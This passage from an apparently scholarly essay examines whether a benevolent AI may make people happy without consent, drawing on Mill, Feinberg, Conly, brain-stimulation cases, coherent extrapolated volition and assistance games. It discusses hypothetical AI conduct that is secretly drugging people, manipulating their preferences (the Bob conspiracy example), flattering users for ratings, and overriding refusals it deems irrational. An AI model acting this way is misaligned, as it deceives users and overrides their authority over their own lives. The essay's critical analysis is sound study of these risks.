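It is less clear whether such a life would contain everything people value. A widow whose mood fell from 12 to 7 when her husband died would still feel better than most people do at a wedding, and she might think this was the wrong way to mourn him. Berridge and Kringelbach also cite evidence that people who rate their happiness above 8 out of 10 tend to have less wealth and education than people who are slightly less happy. This is only a correlation among people with ordinary brains.

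Pearce's supporters can accuse his critics of status quo bias. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test", under which anyone who objects to both increasing and reducing something should explain why the present level is best. Hardly anyone would want to make humans sadder so that they could grieve more deeply, so a critic who objects to reducing sadness needs a reason to think the present amount is about right.

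### What self-direction might add

Self-direction means living by aims and efforts that are one's own. Nozick and Yudkowsky both think it matters apart from the happiness it brings, but they do not distinguish between several things that an AI could supply separately. An example with four chemists illustrates the differences between these things. Each chemist believes she has discovered a new antibiotic by her own work, and all four feel equally happy for the rest of their lives.

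| Chemist | Is the antibiotic real? | Did her own work lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana made the discovery unaided | Yes | Yes |
| Beth followed clues that an AI had secretly planted | Yes | Partly |
| Carla put her name to a finding that an AI had made and given her false memories of making | Yes | No |
| Dina took a pill that gave her the joy and the false memories | No | No |

Dina has lost contact with reality, because there is no antibiotic. Carla's antibiotic is real and may save thousands of lives, but it is not her achievement. Beth did much of the work herself, and a historian might still give her credit. But she lacks full authorship, because the AI had decided in advance what she would find.

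Hedonism implies that all four lives are equally good for the women who live them. Many people would rather be Ana. Yudkowsky's position supports that preference, because he thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He would place no value on beautiful pictures that a screensaver produced in a locked room where nobody saw them. He would also be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out.

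Beth's case matters most for a benevolent AI, which might arrange people's successes rather than drug them. Yudkowsky writes that "an external puppet master" can affect how he values an otherwise identical outcome. In a later essay, *Free to Optimize* (2009), he worries that a powerful AI could leave people little control over their own futures by constantly improving their lives for them. A parent who secretly pays customers to visit her son's shop gives him an income and a reason to be proud, but she also keeps him from learning whether he can run one.

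Effort seems to matter even when the result has no practical use. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky mocks the idea that removing effort always improves life. If people played computer games only to win, easier games would be better, and the best would be a screen that said "YOU WIN" forever. A hedonist can agree that players want something else, because such a screen would be boring. The disagreement begins only if a drug makes staring at the screen as enjoyable as playing.

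At that point the argument rests on intuitions about cases like the four chemists, and a hedonist can question those too. If Dina never learns the truth, it is hard to say when or how she suffers. People may admire Ana more, and the world may be better with her antibiotic in it, but that doesn't have to make her life better *for her*. Yudkowsky's essay does not settle this, because it mostly describes what he wants the future to contain, and someone could share his hopes for humanity and still be a hedonist about wellbeing.

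The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships to flourish. Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot tested a related idea in 1999 by following students as they pursued personal goals. Students whose goals fitted their interests and values kept up more effort and were more likely to succeed. Reaching such goals also improved their wellbeing more than reaching goals adopted out of pressure or guilt.

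This is a good reason for an AI to help people pursue their own aims, at least while it has no perfect drug. But it is evidence only that self-direction makes people happier, which a hedonist can accept. To show that self-direction is also good in itself, researchers would have to compare equally happy people who differed only in how far they directed their own lives, and then decide whose lives were going better, which they could not do by measuring happiness.

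The studies also usually measure autonomy by asking people how free they feel. An AI could produce that feeling too. People on a drug that made them feel capable, loved and in charge of their lives might score high on every questionnaire while lying in bed. If autonomy means actually directing one's life, the questionnaires would be another proxy for it.

Direct intervention may sometimes help people run their own lives. One of the patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens was a woman with long-standing depression. When her doctors switched on the current, she reported no immediate change in her symptoms, but she said she would like to go bowling again. It had been her favourite pastime 12 years earlier, before she became ill.

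## When making someone happy without consent is wrong

Suppose the woman who wanted to go bowling again had refused the operation, and her doctors had implanted the electrodes anyway. She might enjoy the bowling and still have good reason to say that they had wronged her. It would also be wrong for a man's friends to lock him in a room to stop him from taking up smoking at fifty, even though smoking would probably make his life worse.

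Whether the pleasure drug improves people's lives is therefore a separate question from who may decide whether they take it. An AI could do wrong by imposing the drug even if hedonism is true. And if Nozick was right about the experience machine, an adult might still be free to choose that kind of life.

### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if the act:

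1. interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. takes place without that person's consent, and
3. has as its only motive the belief that it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

The second condition can be met without a refusal. Someone who doesn't know her coffee is drugged has not consented, even though she hasn't objected. The third condition excludes a lot of harmful influence. A chatbot that flatters a user because flattery earned high ratings in training is not acting for his good, so its flattery is not paternalistic, even if it harms him.

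Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to define. Threats and lies clearly interfere with a person's autonomy, but it is less clear whether a husband limits his depressed wife's liberty by hiding the sleeping pills. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which also covers interference with how a person makes decisions. The broader definition matters for AI because a machine could change what people want without restricting what they do.

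### Mill, Feinberg and Conly

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people may interfere with an adult's liberty only to protect themselves or others. Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* starts from this principle. Mill had two main objections to forcing people to do what is good for them. The first is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than he does and care less about it, so they tend to interfere in the wrong way. The second is that choosing has a value of its own. Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode".

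Dworkin thinks neither objection supports a nearly absolute ban on interference. If the practical objection is about consequences, it doesn't rule out the cases where interference does more good than harm. And concern for free choice can be a reason to restrict it. Mill accepted this when he argued that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose all their later choices.

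Mill also allowed people to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if they have no time to warn him or no common language with him. Joel Feinberg developed this kind of case in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is not truly the person's own, for instance because he doesn't know the facts or isn't thinking clearly. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. Hard paternalism allows interference even with a voluntary, informed choice.

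In *Against Autonomy*, Conly defends coercion more openly than almost anyone else. She imagines a man about to drink antifreeze he believes is a sports drink. He won't listen, so she grabs his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like this, because people are bad at working out how to get what they want. In her view, neither education nor higher prices help enough, so she would ban cigarettes, for example.

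She also doubts that Feinberg's boundary exists. A motorcyclist without a helmet may know the accident figures but have no vivid idea of life with a brain injury, and no clear point separates knowing from not knowing. In her view, the only test is whether an intervention does more good than harm, taking into account how people feel about being controlled.

Conly wants laws that help people reach *their own* ultimate goals. Most smokers want to live long, healthy lives, so a ban on cigarettes serves their goals. Forcing the drug on a woman who wants real friendships more than constant pleasure would not serve hers.

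### Four ways to end up on the drug

These philosophers' principles give fairly clear answers in most cases, although none of them was writing about an AI with a pleasure drug. The table applies the principles to a drug given secretly, a drug that someone requests after full information, treatment for a depression so severe that it impairs judgement, and gradual persuasion by an AI.

| Case | Dworkin: is it paternalism? | Mill | Feinberg's soft paternalist | Conly |
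|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret drug | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if it defeats people's own goals |
| Requested drug | No, but a ban would be | Allowed, unless it resembles slavery | Allowed if the request is voluntary | A ban might be right |
| Treatment for severe depression | Yes, without consent | Allowed while the patient is not of sound mind | Allowed until she can decide | Allowed if it is worth the costs |
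| Gradual persuasion | Depends on the method | Allowed if open and honest | Allowed if the final choice is voluntary | Wrong if manipulative |

In the secret case, a soft paternalist has no faulty choice to correct, because the AI never gave anyone a choice. It could ask people, and some might refuse by mistake. If a woman believes the drug would damage her liver, and it wouldn't, the AI can tell her so. But she may refuse because she wants to grieve properly for her son. That is a view about what matters, and no fact about livers will change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a man at a window. People may restrain him if he thinks he will float to the ground, but not, on one view, if he is jumping because he thinks spontaneity is important. (Few people would be comfortable with the second half of that.)

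Giving the drug to a well-informed adult who asks for it is not paternalism, though forbidding it for her own good would be. A soft paternalist would check that she understood what she was asking for and wasn't acting on impulse, then let her take it. Mill's remark about slavery still raises a problem, because if nobody who takes the drug can ever want to stop, the first dose is her last real choice about it. A version that wore off every month and left her able to reconsider would avoid this problem.

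Depression gives the strongest case for acting without consent. A patient may refuse treatment because she is certain that nothing can help her, and that certainty may be part of the illness. The encyclopedia suggests that people who know they could become depressed would agree in advance to short-term measures to prevent suicide, check whether they were ill and try to cure them. The aim is to restore the patient's ability to decide, so her doctors should stop overriding her once she can, even if she is still gloomier than they would like. An AI that wanted to maximise her happiness would have no reason to stop overriding her at that point.

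The AI might also diagnose impaired judgement too broadly. If refusing bliss were proof of impaired judgement, nobody could competently refuse it. Evidence that a person cannot decide for herself has to come from something other than her disagreement with the AI, such as delusions or an inability to understand what her doctors tell her.

Persuasion is the hardest case. Mill thought that concern for a person's good was a reason to argue with them or even beg them, but not to force them, so an AI could make an honest case for the drug. But it might also befriend lonely people and lead them to the drug in tiny steps. By the end, they might know all the facts and sincerely want the drug, and their final choice could pass the usual tests for a voluntary one.

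Although Conly defends coercion, she criticises "nudges", small changes in how people see their options, such as putting healthy food at eye level. She thinks nudges can be manipulative, and so fail to respect people's ability to reason. She also thinks they don't work well enough, because people can still choose badly. A superintelligence could probably persuade people far more effectively, so only her complaint about manipulation would apply.

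*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that others define or enforce for them. A man might ask an AI to use every trick it knows to get him running each morning. If it used the same tricks to make him want a drug he had never asked about, he would not have consented to that influence, even if he took the drug willingly.

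### Two patients who asked to stay happy

Doctors have already faced a small version of the second case. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens had relieved his symptoms fairly well. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10.

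| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also save the battery. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people need room for their moods to vary so that they can enjoy good events. The man gave in, but he later stopped coming to his check-ups and the doctors lost track of him.

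In a 2012 paper on the case, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors have no duty to go beyond established therapeutic settings just because a patient wants it, and pointed out that patients don't decide how to calibrate their pacemakers. They did not think that raising a person's happiness this way was necessarily unethical. They objected mainly because nobody had shown that it benefited people and because the treatment was very expensive.

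Lone Frank, who wrote the *Nautilus* article, points out that the comparison with pacemakers is weak, because patients know a good deal about their own moods but few know what their heart rhythm should be. Cost is also a poor argument here, because the man already had the electrodes and only asked for more current. The lack of evidence is a better reason for caution. Nobody could tell from a few minutes at 4 volts how several weeks would affect his judgement, and one more volt had brought most of his anxiety back.

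But his request deserves more weight than it may seem to, because he made it at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal rather than euphoric. He had also experienced both states, unlike almost everyone who accepts or refuses an imaginary pleasure drug. A sceptic could answer that the trial had left him with a craving, and that wanting a feeling again doesn't prove it was good for him.

*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) describes a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Brain stimulation did not reduce her compulsions, but it suddenly made her feel very happy. While it was still having this effect, she begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

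Schermer doubts that medicine excludes happiness as clearly as Denys thought, since doctors already aim at quality of life and perform cosmetic surgery. She still thinks switching off the device was probably justified. If the woman's compulsions kept her from working or seeing friends, feeling cheerful about it did not obviously improve her life. But Schermer accepts that a well-informed patient might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to being disabled and miserable. A doctor who insisted that such happiness wasn't worth having could then be paternalistic.

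Even so, her preference would not oblige him to provide the treatment. Schermer argues that respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted interference but does not entitle them to whatever they ask for. A doctor can therefore decline to turn up the current, and an AI could decline to supply the drug, without claiming authority over how people live.

Some newer brain stimulators adjust themselves, so the machine sets the stimulation instead of the doctor. In interviews for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the researchers raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought patients might mind this more if the device controlled their mood, because people see a tremor as a malfunction but their moods as part of who they are.

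### When people approve afterwards

If someone drags a man away from the unsafe bridge and he then sees it collapse, he will probably be grateful. He has learned a fact, and he judges the rescue by the same values he had before. People on the drug would also thank the AI, but they would be judging by new standards that the drug gave them, so an AI that counts objections only afterwards will find none.

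Suppose a person rates both lives from 0 to 10, once before she takes the drug and once after.

| | Life on the drug | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 7 |
| After the change | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Her earlier self rejects the drug and her later self accepts it. The average, which gives both selves equal weight, favours the drug. If the earlier self's share of the weight is *e*, the drug scores 2*e* + 10(1 − *e*) and ordinary life scores 7*e* + 3(1 − *e*), so the drug scores higher only when *e* is below 7/12, or about 58 per cent. An AI that weighted each self by how long it lasted would give the earlier one very little weight, because she might have a week to decide before forty years on the drug.

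The average also rewards the AI for turning people against their old lives. If the later self still rated ordinary life at 6, its average would be 6.5, higher than the drug's. A drug would therefore do better by this measure if it also made people remember ordinary life as dreary.

A rule that both selves must agree blocks the drug. But if she is already on it, the same rule blocks taking her off, because her later self prefers 10 to 3. The rule preserves whatever state she is in when the AI starts applying it, so the AI needs to apply it before the first dose.

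Schermer, drawing on other philosophers, gives the later judgement more authority. On her view, a change in someone's outlook is really their own if they approve of it afterwards, understand how it came about, and were not forced or unknowingly manipulated into it. Under these conditions, a patient who chose her stimulator and knew what it did could validly endorse the person she had become. The secret drug fails them, however warmly people approve of it later. Schermer notes that some philosophers are stricter and require the person to approve before the change.

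Later approval can also fail to excuse an act that was wrong at the time. If a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, she may not mind and can forgive him, but he still didn't have her permission when he took it. If an AI drugs someone to make them happy, even their forgiveness is suspect, because the AI changed them so that they would forgive it.

### Why neither self is always the right judge

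Always trusting the earlier self may not be safest. A member of a violent cult could give the same four ratings, with life outside at 2 and life inside at 7 while he belongs to it, then 10 and 3 two years after leaving. Most people would trust his later judgement.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this point about AI systems in general. They describe a person by a set of possible scoring functions, one for each state of mind that an AI could bring about, and ask which function we should use to judge the AI's actions. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At first he hates the material and scores it −100, but once it has changed him, he scores it +100 at every step. An AI that adds up his scores as they occur gets a positive total after three steps (−100 + 100 + 100), so it converts him.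 Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers.

Relying on the person's judgment afterwards is no better. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries than to improve her diet. She could end up eating badly but sincerely content, which would have horrified her at the start.

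The assistant has a special reason to follow Alice's original request, because she authorised it to resist her. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this kind of arrangement to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Ulysses knew when the danger would end. If Alice recovers and wants a burger on her birthday, an assistant that still enforces her old instruction is no longer obviously helping her.

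Relying on the initial self's preferences can lead to a worse mistake. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. After he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that judged everything by his original ambition would keep him writing poetry for the rest of his life.

People's wishes can also go wrong without any AI involved. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discussed the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People likewise stop wanting what they cannot have, and their contentment is then poor evidence of whether they have enough. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme taught them that they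 could expect better. If one of them had rated her life at 7 before then, an AI should not have concluded that she needed nothing.

A confident benefactor could misuse this argument to dismiss any refusal as the product of a stunted life. The argument can also be insulting. Many people with locked-in syndrome say they are happy, and outsiders have no good reason to assume they are fooling themselves. Schermer thinks that goals people have adapted to an illness are no less their own. Nussbaum's answer to adapted preferences was mainly to give people real opportunities, such as schooling and decent food, and let adults decide whether to use them. A woman with clean water nearby can still turn it down. An AI that changed her brain so that she no longer minded being thirsty would be adapting her preferences to her deprivation, as the fox did when he stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach.

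Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for judging an AI's influence and find that each either risks bad influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal permits a plan only if the person, in every state of mind the AI could bring about, would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This blocks the drug and spares Bob, but it also forbids talking the man out of the cult if his present self objects. In many situations it allows the AI only to do nothing.

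### A benefactor who knows better and acts on everyone

A superintelligence would weaken Mill's practical objection because it might predict more accurately than a woman herself whether she would regret a marriage or enjoy the drug. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) separates the argument that interference tends to do more harm than good from the claim that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. Only the first depends on the benefactor's ignorance, so better predictions would not answer the second.

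Greater knowledge would also remove some excuses for interfering. A passer-by grabs the man at the bridge because there is no time to explain, but a superintelligence could usually explain the danger in any language and show him the rotten plank. But it would also notice every lapse in people's reasoning. If a small bias is enough to make a choice involuntary, a superintelligent soft paternalist could find grounds to overrule almost anyone.

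If an AI predicts that someone would consent, acting without asking seems harmless for small favours, and friends do this all the time. Altering her mind is different because she may want to decide for herself, and to be free to choose something nobody expected. The prediction also depends on how the AI imagines wording the question, so it could choose a wording she would have said yes to.

Conly's safeguards would also be much weaker. She says that all humans reason badly, so bad reasoning gives no group a claim to rule the others, and she wants elected governments to make paternalistic laws. A superintelligence might not share these human weaknesses. Voters can repeal a foolish ban on cigarettes, but they are unlikely to vote against a drug that has made them content with everything.

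Acting on everyone at once makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the drug has a terrible effect that appears only after ten years. Each person who takes it faces the same risk whether the AI gives it to a thousand volunteers or to all eight billion people. But if only the volunteers take it and the effect appears, a thousand people suffer and everyone else can learn from it. If everyone takes it, the whole species suffers together, and there is nobody off the drug to look after them or to compare them with.

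Even a voluntary drug could put pressure on those who refused it if nearly everyone else accepted. A man who wanted an ordinary life might find that his wife no longer missed him when he was away, and that his friends had lost interest in the band they had started together. The AI would have respected his refusal, but he would still have lost most of the life he wanted to keep.

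## What an AI that cares about people could aim at

An AI that never forced the drug on anyone would still need a goal. Suppose Nora, who has been lonely since she moved to a new city, tells an AI that she wants to be happy. The AI could give her the drug, help her make friends or do nothing, depending on what it is trying to do for her.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of DeepMind lists six possible aims. An AI could follow a person's instructions, carry out their intentions, satisfy the preferences their behaviour reveals, satisfy the preferences they would have if rational and informed, promote their wellbeing, or act on moral values. Other researchers propose that an AI should stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning about it. The table applies these aims to Nora, with instructions and intentions in one row.

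| Aim | What the AI needs to know | What it would do about the drug | Where it becomes paternalistic | Where it neglects her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | What she says and what she means by it | Supply it if she asks for it | Hardly anywhere | She asks for something harmful, or doesn't know what to ask for |
| Satisfy present wishes | What her behaviour shows about her preferences | Supply it if she acts as if she wants it | It acts on a guess without asking | Addiction, ignorance or hardship has shaped her wishes |
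| Satisfy informed wishes | What she would want if she knew more and thought better | Whatever a wiser Nora would choose | She has heard the argument and still disagrees | The wiser Nora has little in common with her |
| Raise measured wellbeing | Which measures track a good life | Give it to her if the measures mostly count feelings | She cares about something else more | Whatever the measures leave out |
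| Stay uncertain and keep learning | How her words and actions reflect her wishes | Ask her, as long as her answer could change its mind | It becomes sure that it knows her wishes | It waits for evidence when she needs help now |
| Act on shared moral principles | Which principles people accept as fair | Probably let her choose it, and never give it secretly | The principles forbid a harmless choice | The principles overlook her needs |

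### Instructions and present wishes

An AI that took Nora literally could give her the drug, because she asked to be happy. Gabriel compares this failure to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. An AI that followed Nora's intentions would understand that she was hoping for company. Language models are already fairly good at working out what people intend.

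But people can have bad intentions. If Nora's son is tired of her phone calls and asks an AI to put the drug in her tea, the AI will do it if it aims only to carry out his intentions. A very fast AI would also face many decisions that nobody had formed any intention about.

The AI could instead infer people's preferences from what they do, but Gabriel explains that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. If Nora watches videos every evening instead of ringing her cousin, she may love the videos, be shy, or think her cousin is busy. Behaviour also reveals little about choices people rarely face, such as whether to take a perfect pleasure drug, which nobody has ever offered Nora.

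Even if the AI worked out her preferences correctly, satisfying them might not be good for her or for others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. People also have preferences about each other, and an AI that counted every preference would have to include that of a man who might want all his neighbours on the drug because he likes a quiet street.

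*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI should treat people's preferences as evidence of their values and reasons, not as the target. It also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. Nora may agree that the drug is a better source of pleasure than a choir and still want to join the choir.

An AI could learn Nora's values by asking about choices she has already made. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. If Nora once turned down a better-paid job to stay near her sick father, the AI could learn more about whether she would want the drug from her reason for that choice than from her salary.

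### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for satisfying informed wishes is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to avoid futures like the one in "With Folded Hands". In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

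Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also account for how they would influence each other as they grew wiser. It would then act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they did not.

Some refusals of the drug resemble Fred's mistake. If Nora refuses only because she is wrong about its side effects, her volition may be to take it. But the AI might also predict that most people would accept the drug after fifty years of study and argument, although they find the idea repulsive now. Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation, while at a long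 distance the wish would be incomprehensible to them.

He proposes that the case for doing something should weaken with distance much faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Under this rule, the AI would be reluctant to drug people just because their wiser selves might approve, but would readily heed those selves' objections.

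Later in the same essay, though, Yudkowsky doubts that such rules belong in the first version, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' design with a better one. He treats the whole procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite, so the protection against the drug would last only if those wishes preserved it.

Yudkowsky's rule for friends is stricter than his rule for the AI. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. An AI might predict much better, and Yudkowsky would sometimes let a person's future horror at her decision outweigh the decision itself. This seems right if she is about to drink poison by mistake, but it is more troubling if the AI predicts that Nora will one day be horrified that she refused the drug.

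Combining everyone's wishes could also harm minorities. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, and he calls this "a real possibility". He still declines to add a list of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted future and could only approve it or switch the AI off. But most Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, partly because of interracial marriage, so a judge might veto moral progress.

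### Assistance games

Yudkowsky's AI would have to work out what people want from a model of their minds. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes an AI that learns what a person wants by working with them. In its game, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot both receive the reward *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; *θ*), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *a*_H, the robot's action *a*_R, and the human's preferences *θ*. The human knows *θ*, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

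The robot's fixed goal is to produce what the human values, whatever that turns out to be. It does not adopt her desires as its own. If it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her coffee without wanting any itself. Because the robot and the human receive the same reward, both gain when the robot learns what she values, so she has a reason to teach it.

In one of their examples, a woman needs paperclips, each worth *θ* to her, and staples, each worth 1 − *θ*. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then it makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.49 and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way concludes only that *θ* is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead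 makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Uncertainty can give the AI a similar reason to ask Nora about the drug. Suppose ordinary help is worth 7 to her, and the AI thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the drug is worth 10 by her own values and a 0.2 probability that it is worth 2. Giving her the drug without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 on average. Asking first, and giving ordinary help if she refuses, is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, provided she answers correctly.

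If *p* rises to 0.99, acting without asking is worth 9.92 and asking is worth 9.97. The advantage of asking has shrunk from 1 point to 0.05, so an AI that found asking even slightly inconvenient might not ask. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith mentions this as a general problem with basing an AI's deference on its uncertainty. The AI may stop deferring once it feels sure, and it might become sure by scanning someone's brain against her will.

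Nora's refusal might not protect her either. What the AI learns from an action depends on how it expects people to behave, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Suppose *p* is 0.8, Nora says no, and the AI thinks 95 per cent of people for whom the drug would be bad refuse it.

| People who refuse although the drug would be good for them | *p* after Nora refuses | Average value of the drug | What the AI does |
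|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 4.4 | Gives ordinary help, worth 7 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 8.3 | Gives her the drug |

An AI that considers most refusals irrational will override them while sincerely trying to give people what they want. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it treat a refusal as a reason not to act, regardless of what the refusal reveals about the person's preferences.

The original game also assumes that *θ* never changes, so it doesn't cover a drug that alters what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change between rounds and scores each round by the person's preferences at the time. This works well for someone who stops liking coffee. But an assistant that could change Nora's preferences would have a reason to make her easier to please, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

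When an AI serves many people, they may mislead it about their preferences to get more of what they want, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In the version the paper studies, people first show what they like by choosing options that affect their own payoffs. Lying lowers those payoffs, so it is less tempting. The AI then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs.

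That sum would be unfair even if everyone were honest. Suppose an AI could supply the drug only through the water. If 90 people would gain 3 points each and 10 would lose 5 each, the total would rise by 220, so the AI would add the drug even if all ten had truthfully said how much they would hate the result.

### Wellbeing that people define for themselves

An AI could instead aim at what is good for people. Gabriel thinks this has advantages, because most people accept that health, security, education, relationships and autonomy belong to a good life. An AI that aimed at these would probably not put Nora in bed on a drip. But it might keep sending her to a choir for the company, even though she hated singing.

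Anderson, Kumar and the other critics of approval training propose a limited version for chatbots, in which companies would offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose whether the chatbot acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks the problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them.

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in her. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for several weeks can keep her from facing the truth. To detect this kind of harm, companies could ask willing users days or weeks later whether they have regrets and whether they are making progress towards their goals, or use established questionnaires about life satisfaction. A cheaper method would score each answer for behaviours that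 psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that those behaviours predict better outcomes.

These measures should be better than a thumbs-up, but the pleasure drug might also score very well on them. The proposal depends on the chatbot being able only to talk and on users' later answers being mostly their own.

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by giving users control. A user would choose the mode, get a brief reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with her, and could overrule it or switch the mode off. They admit that this would not remove all paternalism, because default settings, labels and screen design can still steer people. For example, a company that called one mode "Growth" and another "Basic" would be recommending the first. They want auditors to check these design choices too.

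User control also limits how much the mode can help. Someone who chose the coach on a calm Sunday could switch to the concierge on Friday night, before sending an angry message to her sister. If the company made switching harder for her own good, it would bring back the paternalism the design was meant to avoid.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader aim called positive alignment. They compare most current safety work to a psychology that studies only illness, because an AI can avoid every listed harm and still do little to help people live well. They want AI to support flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction. Users and communities would decide what flourishing consists of, and someone who wanted only an obedient tool could have one.

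They also want many separate institutions to oversee AI, so that no single company or government can impose its idea of a good life. This would make a worldwide drugging programme less likely, but a community can also impose its idea on its members. If Nora's town decided that flourishing meant constant contentment, an AI that took its goals from the town might press the drug on her, while an AI that took its goals from Nora would not. Letting both users and communities define flourishing doesn't settle what the AI should do when they disagree.

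Developers already write down some principles for their models. In constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a list of principles, and developers use the results to train it. Laukkonen and colleagues note that developers tend to use such methods for safety, although they could also teach virtues.

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the six aims, as Mill's principle of liberty does. He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, without first identifying the true moral theory. A hedonist and a critic of hedonism might agree that adults may ask for the drug but nobody may give it to them secretly.

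Such a principle may be harder to build into an AI than a score. Reinforcement learning suits theories in which the goal is to maximise happiness. Gabriel points out that rights, by contrast, rule out some acts even when those acts would make people happier overall.

### Caring slightly, or slightly wrongly

Developers who cannot give an AI exactly the right aim might hope to come close. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another essay in their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this could still end very badly. They imagine a superintelligence that somehow picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of others, and spends a billionth of the universe's resources on it. Even that small share would be plenty for eight billion people.

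They answer that the phrase can mean many things. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite and cruelty along with their kindness, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

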